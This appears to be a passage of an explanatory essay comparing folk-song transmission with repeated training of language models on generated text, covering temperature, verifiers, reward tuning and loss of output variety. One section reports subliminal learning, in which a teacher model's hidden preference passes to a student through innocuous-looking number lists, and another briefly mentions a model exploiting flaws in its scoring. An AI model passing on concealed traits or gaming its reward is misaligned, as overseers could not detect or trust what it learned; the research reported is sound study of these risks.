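If the learners are maximisers, the figure is 95 per cent. When a learner sees an object on which the languages agree, the teacher's response gives no information, and a maximiser always chooses the first language. On any other object, a maximiser goes by what the teacher did. A teacher who speaks the second language therefore produces a first-language learner with a chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 52.5 per cent. A change in the other direction requires a mistake on a disputed object, which has a chance of 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 per cent. In the long run the first language's share is

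52.5 / (52.5 + 2.5) = 95%

The answer would be the same for a prior of 51 or 90 per cent, because a maximiser always picks the more probable option.

Dowman and colleagues found the same exaggeration in a larger model. Their learners expressed each of four meanings with one of four classes of word form, which allows 256 languages. Only four are fully regular, with every meaning in the same class. The prior favoured regularity only weakly, giving those four a combined probability of about 2 per cent. The table shows how often maximisers ended up speaking one of them.

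| Examples each learner heard | Chance of a fully regular language |
|---|---|
| 10 | 58% |
| 6 | 70% |
| 3 | 84% |

Samplers would have stayed at 2 per cent. Maximisers with no bias showed no clear preference, so they need some bias to exaggerate. The journal version, *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007), adds that transmission can hide the strength of a bias from natural selection, so the genes behind it are free to drift.

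Language models are hard to place in this scheme. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as maximising. In that interpretation, training selects the best rule, or parameter setting, and that rule may be "use phrase A 60 per cent of the time". A model can therefore maximise when it learns but still sample when it writes. Training may exaggerate a weak preference for simple patterns, though the simulations suggest that this effect shrinks as learners get more data.

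### Ten generations at temperature 0.8

A temperature below one makes the writing step partly maximising too. If phrase A has a probability of p, software running at temperature T writes it with a probability of

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

This multiplies the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1/T. At a temperature of 0.8, the multiplier is 1.25.

Suppose the corpus uses A 60 per cent of the time, so the log-odds of A are about 0.41. Suppose also that every model writes an unlimited amount of text and the next model fits that text perfectly. After t generations at a temperature of 0.8, the log-odds are 0.41 × 1.25^t. The table shows A's share at several temperatures.

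| Generation | Temperature 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 62% | 61% | 60% | 59% |
| 5 | 78% | 67% | 60% | 56% |
| 10 | 98% | 76% | 60% | 54% |

Drift plays no part here because there is no sampling error. The learning is perfect and nobody filters the text, so the whole change is transmission bias from the generation setting. In the first generation it is only two percentage points. A singer who slightly overused the more common of two phrases would have the same effect if every pupil did so too.

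Rare phrases decline faster. If three phrases start at 60, 39 and 1 per cent, three generations at a temperature of 0.8 reduce the rarest to about 0.02 per cent. It never reaches zero this way, but in a corpus of ordinary size it would soon be rare enough for drift to remove it.

The calculation is exact only when a single token determines the choice between phrases. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) points out that lowering the temperature token by token differs from favouring the most likely whole text. Suppose a text begins with "The" 60 per cent of the time and "A" 40 per cent, and "The" leads to two equally likely sentences but "A" to only one. The most likely sentence starts with "A", at 40 per cent against 30 per cent for each of the others. Software that lowers the temperature at each token will still write "The" more often.

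### The same test on a real model

In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) retrained GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations at several temperatures, without discarding unlikely tokens. The table shows the change in the number of different words each final model used, and its perplexity on human text as a multiple of the starting value (lower is better).

| Temperature | Change in number of different words | Perplexity compared with the start |
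|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −95% | 11.6 times |
| 0.9 | −87% | 7.8 times |
| 1.0 | −43% | 3.8 times |
| 1.1 | +85% | 8.1 times |
| 1.25 | +172% | 45 times |

As in the calculation, low temperatures narrowed the text and high ones spread it out. Srivastava cites a 2024 proof by Marchi and colleagues that if a closed loop runs at any temperature other than 1.0, it ends with either a few outputs or all outputs equally likely, unless enough fresh data is added. In the experiment, the damage was smallest at 1.0 but still considerable. Drift and imperfect fitting remain at that temperature, and the experiment didn't separate their effects.

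At a temperature of 1.0, rare words disappeared while the most common ones became less dominant. "The" fell from 4.9 to 1.8 per cent of all words. Guo and colleagues found a similar combination in their chains, but at a temperature of 0.8. GPT-2 showed this combination only at temperatures between about 0.93 and 1.03. Their result therefore remains puzzling, although the range varied between models.

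A less obvious setting, the random seed, can also speed up the loss of variety. Software picks tokens using random numbers, and the same seed produces the same numbers. *Break Step* (2026) found that seven models lost variety quickly when every generation reused the same random numbers, but kept it when each generation drew new ones. Reused numbers can favour the same tokens each time, which turns random variation into a consistent bias. Srivastava reports that Liu and Han also traced a rapid loss of vocabulary to repeated random numbers and revised their earlier explanation. Some reported cases of fast collapse may therefore result more from reused random numbers than from retraining itself.

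### Inherited parameters

A singer learns from what other people sing, without access to their memories, whereas a model can start with a complete copy of its predecessor's parameters. Farrell observes that an oral tradition does not really exist apart from its performances. A model, however, stores its version of a tradition as numbers, which developers can copy exactly.

Guo and colleagues started each round of training from a fresh copy of the original model, whereas Sumit and colleagues, like Srivastava, continued training the previous round's model.

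If a rare phrase is missing from the new corpus, the inherited parameters may still give it some probability until further training overwrites it. A developer who has kept an old model can also go back to it, much as a singer can go back to a broadside.

The same inheritance lets changes build up over rounds. In the standard runs by Sumit and colleagues, the software always picked the most likely token when its probability was at least 95 per cent. This happened at 73 per cent of the steps at the start and at 90 per cent after five rounds. Each round began with a more predictable model, which then generated more predictable text. Starting each round with a fresh copy of the model would have removed the part of this change stored in the parameters, but not the part already in the text.

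### A love of cats, passed on in numbers

Models can also pick up traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and examines its limits. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program removes any answer that contains anything other than numbers. A "student" model then trains on the remaining answers, and it is sometimes much more likely to name the cat when researchers ask for its favourite animal.

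A pupil may copy a singer's mannerisms without noticing, but the mannerisms are audible. No human pupil could learn from a list of numbers that its author liked cats, even though the numbers carry a trace of that preference. Another team found that the student model no longer picked up the teacher's preference when they excluded from training the tokens on which the two models' predictions differed.

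Cloud and colleagues found no subliminal learning when the teacher and student came from different base models, so sharing a base model seems to matter. Many models are derived from Llama, but Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

They also found that the effect depends on how the student is trained. LoRA, a common method that needs fewer computing resources, keeps a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. One student, a version of Qwen, mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. This rose to 50.4 per cent after it was trained, with a medium-sized addition, on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The figure was 1 per cent with the smallest addition tested and 22 per cent with the largest. When the researchers trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared.

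Those results also depended on the wording around the questions. The tests opened with the same standard instruction as the training, which told the model that it was Qwen. Without that instruction, the 50.4 per cent figure fell to 12.9 per cent.

Subliminal learning therefore seems an unreliable way to pass traits down a line of models, especially if developers retrain all the parameters. It may matter more for the many models that people customise with LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains customised versions, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies there.

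## What does selection by an audience or a filter preserve?

Selection preserves whatever an audience or a filter can recognise, but it reduces variety because it works by discarding. Listeners who know a tune reject wrong notes, and a proof checker rejects invalid proofs. Neither protects a rare verse or phrase that has no effect on what they reject.

The linguist Roman Jakobson and the folklorist Petr Bogatyrev argued in 1929 that a song or tale becomes folklore only once a community accepts it, a test they called "preventive censorship". An unpopular poem can stay in a drawer until later readers find it, but an unwritten song that nobody else takes up is lost when its maker dies. Every song a collector hears has therefore already passed the test.

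A song's survival doesn't prove that listeners approved of it, though. A village can lose a song it loves if the only two people who know it die, and a song can change in ways that no listener wanted. To find out what an audience contributes, researchers have to separate its choices from the changes that singers make.

### The Price equation

George Price, an American who worked on genetics in London, published an equation in 1970 that makes this separation. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, explains it with songs. If each pupil has one teacher, it can be written as

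change in average z = cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × d) / w̄

Here z is a measurable feature of a singer's song, such as its number of ornaments, w is the singer's number of pupils, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, cov(w, z), is positive if singers with a higher z have more pupils. The difference between the pupils' songs and their teacher's is d, and E is the average over all teachers. The first term is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of transmission.

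Suppose a village has four singers, listeners like ornaments, and every pupil forgets two of them.

| Singer | Ornaments | Pupils | Ornaments in each pupil's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 0 | none to count |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Cath | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Dan | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The four singers average 5 ornaments. Counting each teacher once per pupil gives an average of 6.5, so selection adds 1.5. Forgetting takes away 2, so the pupils average 4.5. The songs have become plainer although the audience prefers ornate ones.

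Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner copying five people, and measured how unpredictable the songs were. In the first version, learners preferred singers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but simplified what they heard. In the third, they preferred virtuosos with complicated songs but forgot many of the surprising parts. The songs became simpler in all three, and the graphs look almost identical. A trend towards songs that are easy to sing is therefore not evidence that audiences selected them.

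The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict what the next generation will do. It also requires a record of who learned from whom, which song collections rarely provide. If Dan has two pupils only by luck, they still affect the covariance, so drift can look like selection in a small village. In the online singing experiments, the covariance was zero because every melody had exactly one singer in each generation.

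### What selection costs

A filter can select only among items that differ, and each round of selection removes some of the differences. Suppose a program scores a large set of texts, the scores follow a bell curve, and the program keeps only the highest-scoring texts. The table shows how much the average score rises, in standard deviations, and how much of the variance in scores remains.

| Share of texts kept | Rise in average score | Variance left |
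|---|---|---|
| Best 70% | 0.50 | 49% |
| Best 50% | 0.80 | 36% |
| Best 10% | 1.75 | 17% |

Keeping 70 per cent at random would leave the average and nearly all the variance unchanged. If nothing replaces the variety lost through selection, there is less to select from in each later round.

Filtering can also remove features that the program doesn't score. If a phrase occurs in only one passage and the program keeps 70 per cent of passages, the phrase has a 30 per cent chance of disappearing immediately, even if it has no effect on the score. The chance is higher if the program gives unusual wording lower scores. The quality filter that Guo, Wu and Yiu used preserved systematic sentence structure, but we can infer little from this about whether it would preserve any particular rare phrase.

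### Breeding music from noise

MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, tested how far listeners' choices could shape music without a composer. Their program, DarwinTunes, kept a population of 100 eight-second loops, which began as random sounds. Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012) describes the procedure. Listeners heard 20 loops at a time and rated each on a five-point scale from strong dislike to love. The program paired the ten highest-rated loops and mixed the musical elements of each pair, with some random mutations, to make 20 new loops that replaced the 20 just rated.

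Over 2,513 generations, with 6,931 participants, the noise turned into something like electronic dance music. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, suspected that this reflected the tastes of the people who visit such websites. A different audience might have led to different music.

The researchers then asked people to rate loops from different generations without telling them which generation each one came from. Average appeal had risen quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*. It levelled off below the peak that the researchers estimated from two features listeners tended to like, clear chords and complex rhythms.

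MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation to analyze the plateau and attributed it mostly to less faithful transmission. Listeners could still pick out good loops, but the loops' offspring lost too much of what had made their parents good.

This is probably because the changes that gave listeners new loops to choose from also damaged the loops they had already chosen. Random changes could have done so because they are much more likely to spoil a well-made rhythm than to spoil noise. Mixing two loops can also separate parts that work well together, such as a rhythm and the chords that suit it. The biologist Chris Adami emphasised mixing in a commentary on the study, according to a summary by the BEACON Center, a research centre on evolution.

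*Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution* (Claidière, Kirby and Sperber, 2012) disputes how much this tells us about real music. It objects that the program's mutations were random, whereas people alter songs in particular directions, so selection may matter less in real traditions than it appears to here. It cites iterated-learning experiments, in which artificial languages become structured without any selection.

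The objection leaves the main result intact. The program mutated the music without regard to how it sounded, so listeners' choices must have caused the early improvement. The experiment therefore shows that an audience can shape music on its own, but not how much audiences contribute when singers have preferences too. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a review of whether music evolves cumulatively, sensibly concludes that an account of musical change must include both makers and listeners.

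### Mutating "Ode to Joy"

Listeners can also keep music as it is. In *A digital DNA system favours the superiority of unidirectional inheritance*, Shiju, Arras and colleagues (2025) played Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" through loudspeakers in a noisy room and used software to transcribe the recording into notes, with errors. They repeated the process with each result until they had five versions, each with more errors than the one before.

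In each of four rounds, a panel of volunteers then chose the version they liked best, or disliked least, and that version became the starting point for the next round. The panel began with 13 people, but one, who had a background in music, withdrew because the computer-generated sound had "no music" in it. In a parallel run, the researchers picked a version at random each time.

The panel consistently chose the version with the fewest errors. Biologists call this purifying selection, because it removes harmful changes instead of favouring new ones. In each round, the first version has been through one noisy recording and the fifth has been through five, so a random choice averages three. Over four rounds, random choices add up to about twelve noisy recordings, compared with four for a panel that always picks the first version.

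The panel could slow the damage but couldn't restore a note that all five versions had lost. The researchers acknowledge that because "Ode to Joy" is famous, their volunteers may have been choosing what they recognised, and people who had never heard it might have been more tolerant of a wrong note that sounded pleasant. The study used one tune and one small panel, so it demonstrates such selection more than it measures its usual strength.

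### When listeners follow one another

Real listeners also know what other people like. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up an online music market where 14,341 participants could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants chose without knowing what others had chosen. The rest belonged to one of eight groups and could see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song.

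Seeing the download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, because different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who couldn't see the counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

A simple model shows how following others can have this effect. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After many listeners, every possible split is equally likely, so there is a 50 per cent chance that one song has at least three-quarters of the downloads. If 1,000 listeners had chosen independently, a split that uneven would practically never happen.

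When a song succeeds only because it is already popular, its listeners have amplified the luck of the first few choices. This is not selection as the term is used here, because nothing about the song itself caused its success. A developer who chose web pages for a corpus by popularity would likewise be selecting partly for luck.

### Publishing everything or only what passes

For text, Riis compares two ways of adding to a corpus. In "descriptive" publication, model output enters the corpus without a quality check. In "normative" publication, the text is first scored or checked against a standard, as when a programmer runs tests on new code. The models are simple and use only a few words of context at a time.

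A song in couplets shows what is at stake. Suppose it uses only two rhymes, so that its lines end

```
a a b b a a b b
```

and so on. A model that sees only the previous line's rhyme will find that half the time the next line rhymes with it and half the time it doesn't. The model will therefore choose each rhyme as if by flipping a coin. Both rhymes will be as common as before, but the couplets will be gone.

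To measure such a loss, Riis compares how common each short block of text is in the corpus, p(x), with how common it would be if the short-sighted model had written everything, q(x):

gap = Σ p(x) × log₂(p(x) / q(x))

In the couplets, only four blocks of three rhymes occur (aab, abb, bba and baa), each a quarter of the time. In the model's songs, each of the eight possible blocks occurs an eighth of the time. The gap between the two distributions is 4 × ¼ × log₂ 2, or one bit.

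Riis's second theorem describes where the corpus can settle if it is large enough for chance to play no part. Under descriptive publication, it can settle only where the gap is zero, with no structure beyond what the models can see. This holds even if some of the publishers can look further ahead, because they accept the text as they find it. Under a normative standard that demands longer structure, the gap stays above zero. It can be at most

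L × log₂ s

where L is the number of extra words the publishers can look ahead and s is the size of the vocabulary.

Riis illustrated the theorem with a vocabulary of five symbols. In every generation, models that could see only the two previous symbols wrote a fifth of the corpus, and publishers who worked with blocks of five symbols supplied the rest. When the publishers recycled blocks from the current corpus, the gap fell to almost nothing within 40 generations. When they published from a fixed set of 30 blocks, it settled at 2.57 bits out of a possible 4.64. A label on the graph gives 0.109 for this run, but the caption and appendix both give 2.57. The appendix describes the result as 55 per cent of the maximum, which fits only the higher figure.

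The experiment makes preserving structure look easier than it is. Publishers who draw on a fixed set of blocks put the same structure back in every generation, much as an archive of human writing would, but a filter can keep only what the models happen to write. If a model chooses rhymes by flipping a coin, one eight-line song in 128 will have alternating pairs of rhymes like the original, but only one 16-line song in 32,768 will. A model trained on the chosen songs can still use only the previous line, so it will keep choosing rhymes at random, and the filter will have to discard about as many songs next time. In the Price equation, selection raises the share of songs with this pattern to 100 per cent in every generation, and transmission lowers it again.

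A model that could use the previous two lines would learn the couplets from the chosen songs, and the filter would then matter much less. Modern language models can use thousands of words of context, so they can learn most patterns of this kind. Riis doesn't claim that they behave like the simple models in the theorem. The result matters for them mainly when a text's quality depends on something they can't learn from the text they're given, however much there is.

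Riis also tried a filter on the Conan Doyle stories. It favoured words from which the model could continue for at least five more steps without falling back on a shorter context. The model went longer without falling back, but its prose became more repetitive. Filtering can also remove useful material. For example, a corpus of finished proofs shows what a proof looks like, but it is hard to learn from it how to find one because the failed attempts are missing.

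### How good does a verifier have to be?

Most proposals for preventing model collapse involve avoiding or correcting generated text. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues argue that developers can keep training on it if a verifier selects the good examples. They analyse when this works, and their experiments include news summaries written by Llama-2.

A verifier needn't be perfect. Suppose it accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. Selection then changes the odds that an answer is correct as follows:

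odds after = odds before × a / b

A verifier's effect depends on the ratio of a to b. The table shows how four verifiers affect a model that is right 20 per cent of the time.

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share correct after selection | Share of all answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 26% |
| 90% | 45% | 33% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 71% | 2.8% |

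The verifier in the third row does no better than chance, so it makes the training set smaller without improving it. The verifier in the last row produces the set with the highest share of correct answers but discards nine-tenths of the correct answers it sees. If it accepts mainly answers in a familiar style, the next model will learn fewer ways to answer correctly.

How good the verifier must be also depends on how accurate the first model is. If the questions are yes-or-no and the next model learns whichever answer is more common in its training data, correct answers must be in the majority after filtering. When the first model is right 20 per cent of the time, the verifier must therefore accept correct answers more than four times as often as wrong ones. When the first model is right 60 per cent of the time, correct answers are already in the majority, and even a verifier that accepts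 answers at random will keep them in the majority on average.

These calculations treat all mistakes as equally easy to catch, which they rarely are. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious mistakes and 50 subtle ones, and the verifier accepts 2 per cent of the obvious mistakes and 90 per cent of the subtle ones. On average, 46 mistakes get through, and 45 of them are subtle. The next model trains on fewer errors, but nearly all of them are the kind the verifier usually misses. This is more likely when the verifier resembles the model, since both may get the same things wrong.

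A proof checker has few such blind spots, because it tests every step against fixed rules. It does not assess style, so an unusual proof passes as easily as a conventional one. People judging stories or songs have no comparable rules, and something they find unfamiliar may be a mistake or the part most worth keeping.

### Irish musicians judge a model's tunes

Musicians faced this problem when they judged tunes by folk-rnn, a neural network that writes dance music in a text notation. The network learned from 23,635 transcriptions from thesession.org, which also supplied the Irish tunes in the studies of melodic change. In *Taking the Models back to Music Practice*, Sturm and Ben-Tal used it to generate 30,000 new transcriptions.

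The network's tunes were less varied than its training data even before anyone judged them. The researchers found 3,322 different arrangements of bars and repeats in the training data and only 1,867 in the larger set of generated tunes. The 15 most common arrangements accounted for 43 per cent of the training tunes and 68 per cent of the generated ones.

Sturm and Ben-Tal then published 3,000 of the tunes and asked users of the website for their opinions. One player, who tried them on a whistle, found plenty of traditional-sounding phrases that didn't form coherent tunes. Another complained that the tunes lacked the pattern of question and answer typical of Irish music. The researchers had reached a similar view after studying five tunes chosen at random. The network could handle bars, scales and short patterns, but its phrases often ended weakly and its sections didn't always belong together.

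The musicians noticed the loss of long-range structure, as a listener might notice missing couplets. Other weaknesses were harder to hear. Nobody judging the network's ordinary tunes would have guessed how easily its timing could fail. When Sturm and Ben-Tal gave it an odd opening bar, written with a symbol used in a way that was rare in the training data, it got the length of every bar in the tune wrong. When they wrote the same bar more conventionally, it got the lengths right.

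Opinions of the tunes varied widely. A professional musician who led a workshop performance estimated that about one in five was surprisingly good. Torbjörn Hultmark, a trumpeter who knew less about Irish music, looked at about ten and found them convincing in general. These were the views of a few people who knew that a computer had written the tunes, so one in five is only a rough estimate. Still, their opinions suggest that an expert could find several hundred playable tunes among the 3,000, and that a less expert judge would have kept a different selection.

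The musicians usually changed the tunes. Hultmark slowed down at the ends of phrases and left out notes. To write a jig, Sturm and Ben-Tal had the network produce three versions, kept the first half of one, and asked for three new second halves. They took a few bars from one of these, changed some notes, and carried on this way until the tune was complete. The listeners in DarwinTunes could only choose among variants, but Sturm and Ben-Tal also made new ones at each step.

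One user of the website worried that people might mistake the computer's tunes for traditional ones. Another replied that it would hardly matter, because traditional tunes have had "the spiky bits rounded, the difficult bits made easier" by generations of players, and the same would happen to any computer-written tune that musicians took up.

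## What happens when models are trained to score well?

Training a language model to earn high scores usually makes its answers better and less varied. On tasks with checkable answers, a solution that the model rarely wrote before training can also become its usual one. The same formula explains both effects.

Models are first optimised to predict the text in a corpus. Reward training then optimises them to give answers that people, other models or automatic checks score highly, which moves them away from the corpus.

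### Improving a song before passing it on

In their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson described guided variation, in which learners copy something, improve it by trial and error, and pass on the improved version. A singer might learn a ballad from an aunt, find one line too long for a single breath, shorten it, and teach the shorter line to her pupils. In the terms used for songs, this is a kind of transmission bias.

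Suppose every singer in a village uses four ornaments in a tune that sounds best with eight, and each new singer moves a quarter of the way towards eight. The number rises to 5, then 5.75, then about 6.3. Selection could not raise the number, because listeners would have no better version to choose. Selection also slows as it reduces variety, whereas guided variation slows only as the singers approach the target.

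Reward training looks like guided variation, since a model improves what it has learned before it writes text for later models. But the improvement itself comes from selection among the model's own attempts. In a common method, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe, the model writes several answers to one question and a program scores them. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to

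(r − r̄) / s

where r is the answer's score, r̄ is the group's average and s is the standard deviation of the scores. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. Reward training therefore needs variety within the model, even if no other model exists.

### The formula for a tuned model

A model that only chased high scores might stop writing fluent English or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise

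average reward − β × Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, p(y) is its probability after tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that r(y) − β log(p(y) / p₀(y)) must be the same for every answer, which gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

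where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior.

Suppose a model answers correctly once in a thousand attempts, correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000, so the tuned model is right 96 per cent of the time. If the scores instead reflected taste, an unusual phrase that scored one point less than a common one would become about 22,000 times rarer relative to the common one.

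*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the formula and notes that every answer the original model could give keeps a nonzero probability. This guarantee is weak in a chain of models, because drift soon removes very rare phrases. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which pushes a model towards a narrow set of outcomes, while the penalty only counteracts that push. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, so that good outcomes occur in proportion to their rewards.

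### When raters prefer familiar wording

Rewards often come from a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text, and that this bias would narrow a model's output even if everything else worked perfectly. They write the reward as

r(y) = true quality + α × log p₀(y)

plus noise, using the original model's probability to measure how familiar an answer is. Putting this into the formula for a tuned model gives

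p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

So if α is positive, tuning raises the original probabilities to a power above one. Suppose a model knows four equally good jokes. The table shows how often it tells each one after tuning.

| Joke | Original model | Power of 2 | Power of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 68% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| C | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| D | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

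A low temperature has a similar effect, but training changes the model's parameters, so generating text at a temperature of 1.0 doesn't undo the change.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more familiar answer more helpful. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure familiarity and 0.65 using another.

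This is good evidence that raters reward familiar text, but some of the effect may not be a bias, because the more predictable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer. The figures also don't give the power in the formula, because they measure familiarity per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer.

Tuning doesn't erase all the variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, variety in creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as when they asked for a single answer. By their measure, this recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. When asked to name one American state, models kept choosing a few, such as California and Texas, but the probabilities they listed for all the states were close to how often the names appear in a large training corpus.

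*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap. When prompted to choose evenly among several options, models picked the same one more than 94 per cent of the time.

### Retraining on people's favourites

Selecting which outputs a model trains on can have the same effect as reward training. Some image generators offer four pictures for each request and let the user choose one to enlarge. At least one public dataset contains only the enlarged pictures, so any model trained on it learns from users' favourites.

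Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if this is repeated. In each round the current model generates K candidates, a user picks one with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the user's reward, and the next model trains only on the picks. With a very large K, each round multiplies a picture's probability by e^r and rescales the total. After t rounds, the probabilities are therefore

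p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x) × e^(t × r(x))

This is the formula for a tuned model with β = 1/t. So ten rounds of picking favourites have the same effect as one round of reward training with β = 0.1, even though no developer calculated a reward.

If 1 per cent of a model's pictures are watercolours, and they score one point more than the others, their share rises to 60 per cent after five rounds and 99.6 per cent after ten. The change is slower with only four candidates, because their share can't grow more than fourfold in one round.

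Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1) / K) × variance of e^r / (highest possible e^r)

The gain in average score depends on the variance in scores, as expected under selection. The average eventually reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero. In theory, pictures that tie for the highest score keep their original proportions, but the proof assumes perfect learning from unlimited data. With real samples, drift would keep removing some of them.

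In one experiment, the researchers retrained a generator of small pictures of ten kinds of object, using a classifier in place of a user. When the classifier rewarded aeroplanes, nearly every picture was an aeroplane after ten rounds. A reward can favour particular variants even when it seems neutral. When the classifier rewarded any picture it could classify with confidence, some kinds of object still became much more common than others, probably because they were easier to recognise.

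Real data limit the loss of variety. If half of every training set is real, every kind of picture keeps at least half its original share, because the real half always contains it in its original proportion. Ferbach and colleagues proved that rewards still rise above their starting level with such mixtures. They also proved a limit on how far the model can move from the real data, but only if picks make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates. With four candidates, that is a quarter. In their experiment, a third of the data were picks, and the ten kinds of object stayed about equally common.

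Keeping the real data at a fixed share of the training data matters. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) found that in an accumulating pool, where the real data's share shrinks, a biased filter made rare groups rarer, even though accumulation alone was stable. In a test with many extreme values, the spread stayed at about 2.0 under accumulation alone but fell to 0.24 with the filter.

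### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. For 79 per cent of the requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

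Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores have no suitable baseline. Answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will seem similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, which leaves some of the similarity unexplained. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

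The metaphor of time as a river is hard to dismiss, though. It appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2 per cent of the original answers they re-examined. Comparisons of time to a sculptor, pickpocket or weaver were much less common. But answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tried.

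These studies show that models in use resemble one another, but they don't show that reward training caused this. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the cause by studying Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The table shows how variety of meaning changed on average across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

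| Stage | Reasoning version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating sample answers | −62 | −38 |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | −4 | −23 |
| Earning rewards from automatic checks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

The largest loss of variety came from imitating sample answers, before any training with rewards. Two other models had written the reasoning version's sample answers, so this was itself training on model-generated text. The chat version started from the reasoning version's first stage and regained some variety by training on answers from a wider range of models.

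Versions that went straight from the base model to reward training kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety. They also improved less, solving 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school maths problems, while the reasoning version solved 93 per cent. So their variety may have survived partly because training changed them less.

Some of the lost variety consisted of different wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than a tenth of the narrowing remained on one coding test, but more than half remained on maths problems.

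The wording of the answers stayed as varied as before or became more varied. In story writing, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Guo, Shang and colleagues found the opposite when they retrained a model on its own output. A test that only counts distinct words could therefore miss the narrowing that tuning causes.

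### Why do so many AI poems rhyme?

For *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 5,760 poems in 24 forms and compared them with poems from two American poetry websites.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human poets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems with at least one rhyme | 90.2% | 89.5% | 65.0% |
| Lines that rhyme | 64% | 65% | 29% |
| Stanzas with four lines | 67% | 60% | 17% |

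The comparison is imperfect because the models wrote equal numbers of poems in each form, while the human collection contained 856 sonnets and only seven limericks. But the models also wrote rhymed four-line stanzas when the prompt asked for something else. GPT-4 once wrote five four-line stanzas when asked for a limerick, which has five lines.

*Cultural Collapse* (Heuser, 2025) extends this work to nine language models and 15,018 poems, with a stricter test that requires about four lines in ten to rhyme before a poem counts as rhymed. When the prompt didn't mention rhyme, 95 per cent of the poems rhymed. When it asked for unrhymed verse, 53 per cent still did, compared with 4 per cent of poems by postwar poets.

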